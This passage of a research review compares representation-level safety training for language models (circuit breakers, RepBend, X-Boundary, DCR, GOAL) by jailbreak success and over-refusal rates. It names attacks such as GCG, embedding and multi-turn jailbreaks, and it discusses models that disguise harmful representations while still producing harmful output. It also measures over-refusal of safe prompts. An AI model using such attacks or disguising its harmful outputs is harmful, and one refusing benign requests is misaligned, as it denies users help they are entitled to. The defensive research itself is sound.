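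| Method | Attack success, Mistral 7B | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Benign prompts answered, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6% | 34.0% | 92.0% |
| NPO | 5.8% | 10.6% | 43.2% |
| RMU | 16.2% | 10.8% | 72.4% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2% | 8.6% | 89.2% |
| Circuit breakers, public model | 11.7% | 8.0% | 52.4% |
| RepBend | 3.2% | 3.1% | 89.2% |

NPO lowers the probability of harmful answers and acts only on the model's output. RMU moves harmful representations toward a random vector. On Llama 3, RepBend had less than half the attack success rate of the retrained circuit breakers and answered the same share of benign prompts. On Mistral, RepBend's attack success rate was about a sixth of the retrained circuit breakers' rate.

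NPO is the clearest evidence that the objective can determine what kind of robustness a model acquires. On Llama 3, its average attack success rate was 1.1%, against 3.0% for RepBend, in the five tests that need no special access. In the three that do, its rate was 26.5%, against 3.3% for RepBend. NPO, which trains on outputs, stopped nearly all ordinary jailbreaks but left the model open to attackers who could bypass its first words or alter its input vectors.

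The comparison favours RepBend in one respect, because Yousefpour and colleagues searched over its batch size, learning rate, number of steps, layers and all three weights, but list mostly single settings for the other methods. The two rows for circuit breakers suggest how much such details can matter. Both models use the same loss, but the public one had different training data and settings. On Llama 3, their attack success rates are nearly equal, but one answers 89.2% of the benign prompts and the other only 52.4%, so the choice of loss does not determine over-refusal on its own.

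Zou and colleagues varied both the loss and the data on the same model, which comes closer to a proper test of the bottleneck claim. With the data fixed, their cosine loss gave an average attack success rate of 2.5% across six kinds of test on Llama 3. A loss that moves harmful representations toward a fresh random vector at each step gave 9.7% when the vector had only positive entries. Training failed when the random vectors were centred on zero, and RMU's loss did not converge either.

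Zou and colleagues then kept the cosine loss and changed the data. Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may not produce the internal state that a successful jailbreak produces. They therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. This lowered the attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. The change resembles selecting harder examples, because it trains the model on states that the refusal mechanism normally prevents.

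The choice between the two losses that worked made a difference of 7.2 percentage points, and the change in harmful examples made a difference of 3.3. On these figures the objective had the larger effect, but a different pair of losses or a different change to the data could reverse the order. The ranking of the losses also changed with the model. On Mistral, RMU's loss trained successfully and gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss, 2.8% against 7.0%, although chat quality fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a ten-point scale.

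Zou and colleagues also trained a separate Llama 3 model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalised better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. On Mistral, a mismatch between training and test categories mattered less. At least on Llama 3, therefore, a good loss does not remove the need for varied examples.

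A last comparison in the same paper suggests that most of the gain may require neither a special loss nor near misses. Zou and colleagues used the same examples to train a simple classifier that detects harmful answers from the model's activations and stops them. They set it to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the circuit-breaker model did. Across five settings on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time on the original model, 9.0% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The classifier achieved about 80% of the circuit breakers' reduction without changing any representation. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier and could probably have done better if they had.

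### Generating harder harmful examples

Simko and colleagues combine their loss with a method for producing harder harmful examples. The idea comes from latent adversarial training, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, studied as a defence against failures that developers have not anticipated. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model fail and trains on them. Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations instead. Its objective is

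min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the model before a chosen layer, g is the part after it, θ stands for the weights of both, and yᵢ is the correct output for input xᵢ. The inner step finds the change δᵢ to the activations, within a size limit ε, that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct output despite this change.

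Casper and colleagues alter the model's activations rather than its inputs because the space of possible inputs is too large to search. Activations represent concepts more compactly, so altering them may trigger a failure for which nobody has found a prompt. But some of the altered activations may be impossible to produce with any real prompt, in which case training against them is stricter than necessary.

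Casper and colleagues' experiments offer some support for the idea that difficulty matters. As a control, they trained models on random changes to the activations that were the same size as the worst-case changes. With a well-chosen layer, the worst-case changes usually gave a better combination of robustness and accuracy on ordinary data. The advantage over ordinary adversarial training was large in image classification but only about 1% in text classification. In text generation, it depended on the dataset. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer. The largest model they used was Llama-2-7B-chat, and they did not test jailbreaks.

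Their changes were untargeted, meaning they increased the loss without aiming for a particular bad output. A later variant, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) summarises, directs the changes at specific harmful behaviours. The small network that Simko and colleagues insert is also targeted, since they train it to bring out harmful responses. Every 30 steps, they replace it with a new one at a randomly chosen layer, and they update it in between so that it continues to work as the defence improves. During training, 30% of the harmful representations come from the model with this network in place and 70% from the model without it.

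Simko and colleagues call this adversarial hard negative mining, but the name fits only partly. In the harmful term of their loss, a generated representation is the anchor, not the negative. Generated representations help form the negative for benign texts, but only as part of the batch average.

It is also uncertain whether the generated representations are hard in the sense of resembling benign ones. The module's training rewards harmful responses and includes no measure of closeness to benign text. However, a model that is about to comply with a harmful request may well represent it more like a benign one, which would make the generated representations hard. Comparing how far the generated representations and those of ordinary harmful texts are from benign ones would settle the question.

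The search takes a lot of compute. Training with the module takes up to 12 hours on one GPU for Llama 3 8B, compared with 20 minutes for circuit breakers on an older GPU.

### The ablation

Simko and colleagues trained four models, A1 to A4, adding one component at a time. All four include the KL term. The table shows how many of the 41 harmful behaviours their embedding attack, which targets the input vectors, drew from Llama 3 8B in at least one of its six settings. The attack succeeds when the StrongREJECT judge scores an answer's harmfulness above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

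| Model | Loss and data | StrongREJECT | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Keeps benign texts in place and moves harmful ones away | 9 (21.95%) | 38 (92.68%) |
| A2 | A1, plus a pull toward the harmful mean | 3 (7.32%) | 32 (78.05%) |
| A3 | A2, plus a push of benign texts away from that mean | 5 (12.20%) | 27 (65.85%) |
| A4 | A3, plus generated harmful examples | 2 (4.88%) | 31 (75.61%) |

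For comparison, StrongREJECT counted 37 successes against the original model, 12 against the public circuit-breaker model and 16 against the public RepBend model.

The clearest improvement comes from a change in the objective. Between A1 and A2, successes fall from 9 to 3 by StrongREJECT and from 38 to 32 by the HarmBench judge. The only difference between the two models is the pull that gathers harmful representations around their mean. RepBend also became much less safe without its clustering term, so two groups have found that this component matters. One possible reason is that clustering leaves the model less able to tell harmful requests apart, and it needs to tell them apart to write a specific answer. (It amounts to a deliberate collapse of one class, which would be a training failure if it spread to benign text.)

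There is weaker evidence for the term that pushes benign and harmful texts apart, which is the most recognisably contrastive part of the loss. From A2 to A3, attack successes rise from 3 to 5 by one judge and fall from 32 to 27 by the other. Under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the success rate on the HarmBench judge was 1.4% for A2 and 0% for A3. These figures show little effect in either direction, although Simko and colleagues conclude that the term is important.

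They also conclude that A4, the model with generated harmful examples, performs best. This claim matters most for hard negative selection, and it rests mainly on the fall from 5 successes against A3 to 2 against A4. The evidence for A4 is strongest if both behaviours that broke A4 also broke A3. The models then differ on three behaviours, all in A4's favour. If neither model were better, three differences would still all point the same way a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all come up the same a quarter of the time.

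Other results favour A3. By the HarmBench judge, successes rise from 27 against A3 to 31 against A4. Simko and colleagues also tested REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger version of GCG, on 80 behaviours. It never succeeded against A3, but it succeeded against A4 three times by the HarmBench judge and twice by StrongREJECT. The difference between three successes and none is as weak statistically as the result in A4's favour. In the embedding attack, A4 did better than A3 in two settings, worse in one and the same in three, by StrongREJECT.

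Simko and colleagues find that the HarmBench judge often counts an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense, which may explain why the judges disagree. The generated examples may therefore have produced a model that starts to comply more often but writes something useful less often. For someone worried about real misuse, that would be an improvement. But this explanation cannot account for the REINFORCE-GCG result, where both judges rated A4 as the weaker model.

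Together, the counts are compatible with either a modest benefit from generated examples or none. Each row represents one trained model, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. Simko and colleagues added the generated examples only to the full loss. Adding them to A1 as well would be useful, because a weaker objective may leave more for hard examples to fix. Without that comparison, the ablation cannot show whether the objective and the examples can substitute for each other.

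The gap between A2 and the public RepBend model is larger, with 3 successes for A2 and 16 for RepBend. The two have similar objectives, and Simko and colleagues adapted RepBend's training data. But A2 adds a margin, uses a different distance and a heavier KL weight, and trains for more than twice as many steps. The gap is consistent with the view that the details of the objective matter, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

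### What the losses cost

A loss that moves representations could easily damage the model's other abilities. Simko and colleagues checked for such damage in Llama 3 8B with standard tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answers.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, written answers |
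|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 75.4 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 63.6 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| RepBend | 60.3 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| A1 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 49.0 |
| A2 | 63.8 | 73.8 | 45.3 |
| A3 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| A4 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 44.6 |

Only RepBend shows serious damage, with its GSM8K score falling from about 75% to 49%. In the examples that Simko and colleagues give, the model breaks down partway through a calculation. In one, it starts correctly on a problem about counting the insects in a garden, then produces a string of meaningless syllables. One would expect this if training had moved some benign representations into the region meant for harmful ones.

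Yousefpour and colleagues report a very different result for the same method and base model, with the GSM8K score falling only from 74.5% to 73.0%. Their scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. Sampling error with 200 questions is only a few points, so it cannot explain the difference between the two groups' results. The groups used different evaluation software, and differences in how it presents the questions may have contributed. On Mistral, Simko and colleagues found that RepBend did not lower the GSM8K score, which was 42.2% compared with 41.8% for the original model. The damage therefore seems to depend on the model and the test, and it would be wrong to treat it as a fixed consequence of using unbounded distances.

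The two groups also got very different results from embedding attacks on RepBend. Yousefpour and colleagues report a 3.3% success rate on Llama 3. Simko and colleagues, also using the HarmBench judge, found success rates between 2% and 37% in individual settings, and 73% when they counted a behaviour as broken if any setting worked. Much of RepBend's apparent robustness to these attacks depends on how hard the attacker tries.

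The triplet loss worked well on Llama 3 but was less successful on Mistral 7B, where Simko and colleagues kept the same settings. By StrongREJECT, the embedding attack succeeded on 14 of 41 behaviours against the triplet model, compared with 17 against circuit breakers and 38 against the original model. By the HarmBench judge, it succeeded on 40 against the triplet model and 35 against circuit breakers. General abilities stayed intact. On Mistral, the triplet loss was therefore at best a small improvement over the older circuit-breaker objective, and by the HarmBench judge it was worse.

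None of the three capability tests in the table uses benign prompts written to look harmful, so a model could score well on all of them and still refuse many reasonable requests. Zou and colleagues separately measured refusals in a sample of 500 real, non-toxic conversations, and the rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. The benign texts whose representations training preserves already included the XSTest prompts, which are safe but resemble harmful requests, so even this early objective-centred method relied on some careful selection of data.

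### When representations move but outputs stay harmful

All these losses reward moving harmful representations, on the assumption that a model whose representations have moved far enough can no longer produce the harmful text. Simko and colleagues also use displacement to measure success. They altered 159 harmful behaviours with random capital letters and translations into five languages, then divided the distance training had moved each altered version by the distance it had moved the original. They took the smallest ratio for each behaviour and averaged these across behaviours. A value near 1 means that even the least affected version moved almost as far as the original.

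With Euclidean distance, the score rose from 0.70 for A1 to 0.78 for A2 and 0.80 for both A3 and A4. With cosine distance, the scores for A1 to A4 were 0.54, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.70. These results suggest that a fuller objective generalises better to new formats, and that the generated examples may help a little. But the score does not measure whether the model still produces harmful text, and the differences between A2, A3 and A4 do not match the attack results.

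*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that a model trained with circuit breakers might learn to shift or disguise its harmful representations without making harmful outputs much less likely. The paper presents this as a possibility to guard against, not as an observed result. The concern arises partly because the paper adds a second loss, which trains the model to prefer useless harmful-looking answers (honeypots) over usable harmful ones. A model could satisfy that preference while still giving both kinds of answer a high probability.

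Their remedy is to constrain the output directly. For each harmful or honeypot text, they add a penalty of the form

max(0, m − CE)²

where CE is the model's average loss per token on that text and m is a threshold. A low CE means that the model finds the text likely. With a threshold of 5, for example, a harmful answer with a CE of 2 would incur a penalty of 9, and the penalty would disappear once its CE reached 5. Representations may then move in any way, but the harmful text has to become unlikely. The penalty has a cut-off like the one in the triplet loss, so harmful texts that the model already finds very unlikely contribute nothing to it.

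A related problem affects reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model may produce harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. Their method, CRAFT, therefore applies the contrast to reasoning traces instead of prompts and answers. A first phase separates safe traces from unsafe ones and places a third group, labelled "rethink", between them. This group already lies on the boundary in the original model, so CRAFT gives borderline cases their own position instead of treating them as especially hard negatives.

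The second phase uses reinforcement learning with three rewards. One favours hidden states close to the safe traces and far from the unsafe ones, and another favours a safe final answer. The third rewards agreement between the two:

R = 1 − |p − q|

Here p is the probability of safety estimated from the hidden states, and q is a separate evaluator's probability that the final answer is safe. If the answer looks safe (q = 0.95) but the hidden states do not (p = 0.20), the reward is only 0.25. A consistently unsafe model would score well on this reward, so the method needs the other two rewards as well.

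Luo and colleagues tested CRAFT on two reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The abstract of *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* gives average improvements over the original models of 79.0% in reasoning safety and 87.7% in final-answer safety, while the conference slides give 82.1% and 89.6%. Either pair suggests that a richer objective can make a large difference. However, these figures reflect the combined effect of the contrastive phase and the reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the arrangement of the representations.

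## The view that the missing examples are safe prompts that look harmful

The losses compared so far act mainly on harmful text, and most of their results measure how many attacks succeed. Researchers who hold the third view think a model also needs to learn which prompts it shouldn't refuse, and harmful examples can't teach it that. If the only benign text in training is plainly harmless, a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that resembles an attack, and training won't penalize it for doing so.

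Suppose a model scores each request from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to an attack. The harmful training examples score above 0.6 and the benign ones below 0.2, so any refusal threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 fits the data. Adding subtler attacks that score 0.4 rules out the higher thresholds, so it can only move the boundary toward the benign side. A question about how meth harms the body, an example from *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), might score 0.35. A threshold of 0.3 would block it, and only safe training examples with similar scores would expose the mistake. If safe and harmful examples overlap on the score, no threshold separates them, and the model has to learn a better measure than resemblance.

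Lu, Liu and colleagues found that over-refusal rose when they added attacks to the training data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, first on ordinary harmful requests and answers, then with added harmful answers obtained through multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. With the added answers, the success rate of one such jailbreak, ActorAttack, fell from 36.5% to 16.5%, but refusals on OR-Bench, a machine-written set of safe prompts that look harmful, rose from 14.3% to 36.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 63.0% to 15.5% and refusals on OR-Bench rose from 6.7% to 34.0%.

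*HaloGuard 1.0* reports a cruder version of the problem in an early design of its open safety filter. That design translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages, so the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The cause is the same as for near misses, because a feature that appears only in the harmful examples becomes evidence of harm, although this sentence is not a near miss in any ordinary sense.

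### How refusal spreads to safe prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread by looking at gradients. Let g(x) be the gradient of log p(refuse | x), the direction in weight space that most increases the model's tendency to refuse prompt x. A training step that teaches the model to refuse x moves the weights by η·g(x), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the effect on a different prompt x′ is approximately

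Δ log p(refuse | x′) ≈ η · ⟨g(x′), g(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. Suppose η is 0.01 and the gradient for a toxic training prompt has a dot product of 10 with the gradient for another toxic prompt, 7 with that for a safe look-alike and 0.5 with that for an ordinary request. One training step then raises the log-probability of refusal by 0.10, 0.07 and 0.005, respectively. The increase for the look-alike is 70% of the increase for the other toxic prompt, even though the model never trained on the look-alike.

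This is a simplified version of their analysis, which works with the model's scores for every possible first token of the answer. They consider only the first token because earlier research found that it largely decides whether the model refuses. Their similarity measure is

K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

where J(x) contains the derivatives of those scores with respect to the weights. They reduce this matrix to one number, its overall size, and divide by the value for x′ paired with itself. In a sample of 25 toxic prompts, 25 safe look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests, the similarity between the toxic prompts and the look-alikes was high at the start of refusal training and stayed high throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently does not teach the model to treat the two kinds separately, so each lesson in refusal keeps spilling over.

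The size of a matrix has no sign, however. A large value shows that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, without showing whether it makes refusal more or less likely. Chen and colleagues use a signed measure that closes this gap. For a near-miss safe prompt, they define the preference for refusing as

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

If ḡ is the average loss gradient of the harmful examples, one step on them changes m by about

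Δm ≈ η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

where g_refuse and g_help are the loss gradients for refusing and for answering the safe prompt. The preference for refusal grows whenever the harmful gradient has more in common with refusing the safe prompt than with answering it. Chen and colleagues tested a slightly stricter condition on 200 held-out look-alikes in each of three models. It held for between 70% and 84% of them, depending on the model and the stage of training.

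This is good evidence that the spillover exists, but the predicted change in m correlated only weakly across prompts with the change after an actual step (0.24 to 0.37), which leaves a lot unexplained. Chen and colleagues also say the coupling need not be the only cause of over-refusal.

### The three losses in X-Boundary

One response is to add near-miss safe examples to a method that already works well against attacks. Lu, Liu and colleagues start from circuit breakers. As before, r is a frozen model's representation and r′ is the new model's. The subscript b marks benign text and h harmful text, while s now marks a near-miss safe exchange and f a refusal of a harmful request. The three losses are

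L_retain = ‖r_b − r′_b‖

L_erase = ReLU( cos(r_h, r′_h) )

L_separate = ReLU( cos(r′_f, r_s) )

The "retain" and "erase" losses are the two circuit-breaker terms, and their benign set contains ordinary conversations, near-miss safe exchanges and refusals. The "separate" loss is new.

The separate loss pushes refusals of harmful requests away from near-miss safe exchanges, although the paper's introduction describes it as pushing away the harmful exchanges themselves. Lu, Liu and colleagues reason that training will move most harmful exchanges to where the refusals are, so separating the refusals from the safe look-alikes will separate the harmful exchanges too. But no term in the loss pulls harmful exchanges toward refusals. Any perpendicular direction satisfies the erase loss, and if a harmful exchange ends up away from the refusals, the separate loss does not act on it.

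The pairing makes more sense as a direct measure against over-refusal. A model that represents a safe question and its answer much like a refusal is probably close to refusing that question, and the separate loss pushes the two representations apart. This conflicts with the retain loss, which is meant to keep the representations of refusals fixed. Changing the loss weights during training settles the conflict. On Llama 3, the weight of the separate and erase losses starts at 10 and falls to about 4 over 180 steps, while the weight of the retain loss rises from 0 to about 6. The representations of refusals can therefore move early in training and are held more firmly later.

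For the near-miss safe examples, Lu, Liu and colleagues took up to 500 prompts from the OR-Bench collection, excluded those in its test set, and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. The training algorithm draws pairs from a prepared set rather than searching for the refusal closest to each safe exchange, so the method selects near misses by their source and does no mining in the metric-learning sense.

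### Whether the data or the loss reduces over-refusal

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Lu, Liu and colleagues add one component at a time. The ActorAttack column gives the attack success rate. The other columns give the percentage of prompts refused in four sets of safe prompts that look harmful. All of these sets except the handwritten XSTest are machine-generated.

| Training | ActorAttack | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
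|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 36.5 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| Plus multi-turn attacks | 16.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| Plus near-miss safe examples | 15.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
| Plus the separate loss (X-Boundary) | 16.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

The third row shows the circuit-breaker model, an alternative to X-Boundary. Both let 16.5% of ActorAttack attempts through, but X-Boundary refuses 8.4% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 23.6% for the circuit-breaker model, and 8.0% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 36.0%. Its refusal rates on those two tests are at or near the original model's. On PHTest, however, it refuses about twice as many prompts as before training.

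On Llama 3, most of the reduction in over-refusal comes from the added data. Averaged over the four tests, near-miss safe examples in the retain set lower it by 15.1 percentage points, and the separate loss lowers it by another 5.0. The relative contributions are different on the other two models, and they also depend on whether the average includes OR-Bench, which shares its source with the training prompts.

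| Fall in over-refusal, in percentage points | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, from the data | 24.3 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| OR-Bench, from the loss | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Average of the other three, from the data | 12.0 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Average of the other three, from the loss | 5.4 | 9.8 | 10.4 |

On OR-Bench, the data accounts for nearly all of the drop in over-refusal and leaves little for the loss to reduce. On tests from other sources, the loss reduces over-refusal more than the data does for Qwen, and slightly more for Mistral. For Qwen on OKTest, the data alone made over-refusal slightly worse, and the loss then lowered it by 11.7 points. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on one type of look-alike teaches a model about that type, and the separate loss helps it apply what it learned to other types. Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest something similar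 for XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts they describe as manually crafted and which may therefore differ from their synthetic training data.

This ablation cannot fully distinguish the effect of the separate loss from that of the near-miss safe examples. The loss needs those examples to form its pairs, so any test can measure only what it adds to their effect. The tables also give one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

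Near-miss safe examples can make a model easier to attack. When Lu, Liu and colleagues varied the number of these examples, adding more generally reduced over-refusal but let more attacks succeed. On Mistral, adding them without the separate loss raised the success rate of RedQueen, another multi-turn attack, from 11.5% to 30.0%. With the separate loss, the rate was 13.5%. Llama 3 showed no such trade-off, since its RedQueen rate stayed at or below 1% throughout. A model can evidently learn too broadly that alarming requests are fine, and the separate loss seems to guard against this in models where it is a risk.

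The best number of examples also varied widely. Lu, Liu and colleagues searched for it separately on each model and chose 500 for Llama 3, 200 for Mistral, 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With those 50 examples and the separate loss, the 14B model refused 4.0% of OR-Bench and 8.3% of PHTest, compared with 32.0% and 64.3% for circuit breakers. ActorAttack succeeded about equally often, at 25.0% and 23.5%. If 50 prompts can make so large a difference, the retain set's main problem must have been a missing kind of example rather than its size.

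### Circle loss and DCR

Lu, Xu and colleagues add a separate stage before refusal training. If a model learns to refuse toxic prompts while it still treats safe look-alikes as similar, it will refuse those too, so this stage teaches it the difference first. The stage, called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), uses Circle loss, which computer vision researchers introduced in 2020.

Each batch mixes toxic prompts with near-miss safe ones. For any anchor, the positives are the other prompts of its own kind and the negatives are all prompts of the other kind. With s for cosine similarity, the loss for one anchor is

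L = log[ 1 + Σ_p exp( γ·α_p·(0.75 − s_p) ) · Σ_n exp( γ·α_n·(s_n − 0.25) ) ]

α_p = max(0, 0.75 − s_p)

α_n = max(0, s_n − 0.25)

Positives should have a similarity of at least 0.75 and negatives at most 0.25. These targets follow from the margin of 0.25 chosen by Lu, Xu and colleagues, who also set the scale γ to 16. The weight α measures how far a pair is from its target. Since the exponent multiplies α by that same distance, a pair's influence grows very quickly with its hardness.

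If three negatives have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are 0.65, 0.25 and 0. Their terms in the second sum are exp(16 × 0.65²) ≈ 860, exp(16 × 0.25²) ≈ 2.7 and exp(0) = 1. The push on each negative is proportional to its term times its weight, so the hardest one receives more than 99% of the total. The easiest one receives none because its similarity already meets its target.

Of the safety methods so far, this is the closest to hard negative mining in metric learning, because circle loss compares each toxic prompt with actual safe look-alikes and concentrates on those the model most confuses with it. The three losses in the previous section instead used a harmful text's own old position as its negative. Circle loss also has a cut-off past which a pair produces no gradient. If the safe prompts were all obviously harmless, such as soup recipes, most pairs would probably start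 closer to their target and contribute less to training.

The stage uses only the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts from a public collection of human preference data, and it takes less than a minute of GPU time. Lu, Xu and colleagues apply the loss at a middle layer (13 or 15) and freeze all later layers. Refusal training follows as usual.

Their measurements suggest that look-alikes are close together in these models' activations. They sorted the XSTest prompts into two groups by activation, without using the labels, and the groups matched the true division less than 76% of the time at every layer. But Balani and Panda's trained classifier separated the English XSTest prompts almost perfectly. The two studies used different models and also different methods. Unsupervised grouping follows the largest differences between prompts, which may be in topic or phrasing. Activations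 can therefore contain information about harm even if it doesn't dominate the distances between them, and training with a loss on those distances could make it dominate.

Lu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that reducing the similarity of two prompts' activations reduces their gradient similarity, but the printed proof does not establish this. They show that a quantity A is at most B and that C is at most B, then conclude that A is at most C, which doesn't follow. They also assume that the later layers are frozen, which is true during the contrastive stage but not during the refusal training afterwards. The evidence for the link is therefore empirical. In a sample of 25 prompts of each type, gradient similarity between toxic prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after the contrastive stage. The safe prompts in the sample came from XSTest, so the model had already trained on them.

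### The same look-alikes in ordinary fine-tuning

The comparison between DCR and a baseline called STL-aug is the most informative about the role of the loss. Both build on STL, a standard recipe that fine-tunes a base model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. STL-aug adds the 250 XSTest prompts to this mixture, while DCR uses them in its contrastive stage instead. The table gives the share of safe prompts that each model answered, except in the last row, which gives the share of the model's answers to harmful prompts that a judge rated safe. CoCoNot is another set of safe prompts that look harmful.

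| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, STL | Qwen2.5-7B, STL-aug | Qwen2.5-7B, DCR | Llama-3-8B, STL | Llama-3-8B, STL-aug | Llama-3-8B, DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| CoCoNot | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| OR-Bench | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| OKTest | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| PHTest | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
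| Safety | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

DCR does better than STL-aug on every set of look-alikes, at nearly the same level of safety. Apart from XSTest, the largest differences are on OR-Bench, where DCR scores 0.71 against STL-aug's 0.53 on Qwen, and 0.85 against 0.59 on Llama. On Llama, adding the look-alikes to ordinary fine-tuning did not improve the OR-Bench score.

XSTest served for both training and testing here, so its row shows how well each method learned its own training prompts and is weak evidence of generalisation. After four passes through the data, the STL-aug baseline still failed to answer 26% of these prompts on Qwen and 16% on Llama, although it had trained on helpful answers to them. The 250 look-alikes may have had too little weight, since they made up only about 1.2% of its 21,250 examples. The contrastive stage gave them a far larger share of its updates.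 It also used 500 toxic prompts that were not in STL-aug's training data, and changed all the weights up to the chosen layer, whereas STL-aug trained only a small set of added weights. DCR's advantage may therefore come partly from emphasis and extra data, and only partly from the contrastive loss.

The amount of toxic data clearly matters within DCR. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu, Xu and colleagues kept the 250 safe prompts fixed and varied the number of toxic ones. With 250 toxic prompts, compliance on XSTest was 0.85. With 500 it was 0.98, and with 1,250 it fell to 0.92. They suggest that too few toxic prompts cover too little ground, while too many drown out the look-alikes. (On OR-Bench, the scores for this model are less reliable, because the paper gives both 0.83 and 0.93 for the same configuration.)

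DCR can also make a model worse at other tasks. On Llama 3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science knowledge, fell from 0.45 under both baselines to 0.39, and accuracy on the harder half of the ARC science questions fell from 0.55 under STL-aug to 0.51. MMLU barely changed. On Qwen2.5-7B the effects were mixed. OpenBookQA fell from 0.47 to 0.44, but both ARC scores rose by 8 or 9 points. To measure the quality of written answers, Lu, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose between each model's answers and those of STL, so that 50% means equal quality. DCR's win rate was 45.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 46.0% on Llama 3, while STL-aug's stayed within half a point of 50%. Longer contrastive training lowered DCR's win rate, which on the 1.5B model was 51.8% after three passes and 44.3% after five.

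### Separating gradients as well as representations

If refusal spreads through similar gradients, one could also change the gradients directly. Chen and colleagues do this with GOAL, a method that combines a contrastive loss with a correction to the training updates.

They first collect the gradients of 200 harmful examples paired with refusals. These gradients resemble one another so much that a few directions describe most of their variation. Chen and colleagues keep the ten most important directions and call the space they span the refusal subspace. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector inside this subspace. During training, harmful and ordinary benign examples contribute their gradients unchanged. A near-miss safe example whose helpful answer has gradient g contributes

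g̃ = g − Pg

Its update then has no component along the ten refusal directions, and the rest still lowers the loss on the helpful answer. But the discarded part may have contained useful corrections. Chen and colleagues derived a condition under which discarding it weakens the preference for refusal, and found that 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes met that condition.

The contrastive part is a variant of Circle loss at the final layer. It compares each harmful or near-miss safe prompt with up to 64 recent examples of each kind, which the training program stores between batches. The training set has only 500 prompts: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 near-miss safe.

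The ablation separates the effect of the data from that of the method better than the DCR comparison does, because it includes ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. The figures below show the share of safe prompts answered, as an unweighted average across XSTest, PHTest, OKTest, CoCoNot and the hard part of OR-Bench.

| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
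| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Contrastive loss only | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Gradient correction only | 82.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% |
| GOAL (both) | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

On the two Llama models, fine-tuning on the data raised compliance by about 24 points, and GOAL's two components together added 5 or 6 more. But on Gemma, fine-tuning added about 4 points and the two components added 10. The contrastive loss alone added only about 1 point on each Llama model and 4.6 on Gemma, and the gradient correction added more on all three models. Safety scores stayed high throughout. For example, Llama 2 7B trained with GOAL responded safely to 96% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, the same as the original model.

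The near-miss safe examples account for only part of the improvement from fine-tuning, since the same step also introduced 200 ordinary requests with GPT-4o's helpful answers. The Llama 2 chat models were also unusually prone to over-refusal, so there was a lot for simple fine-tuning to correct.

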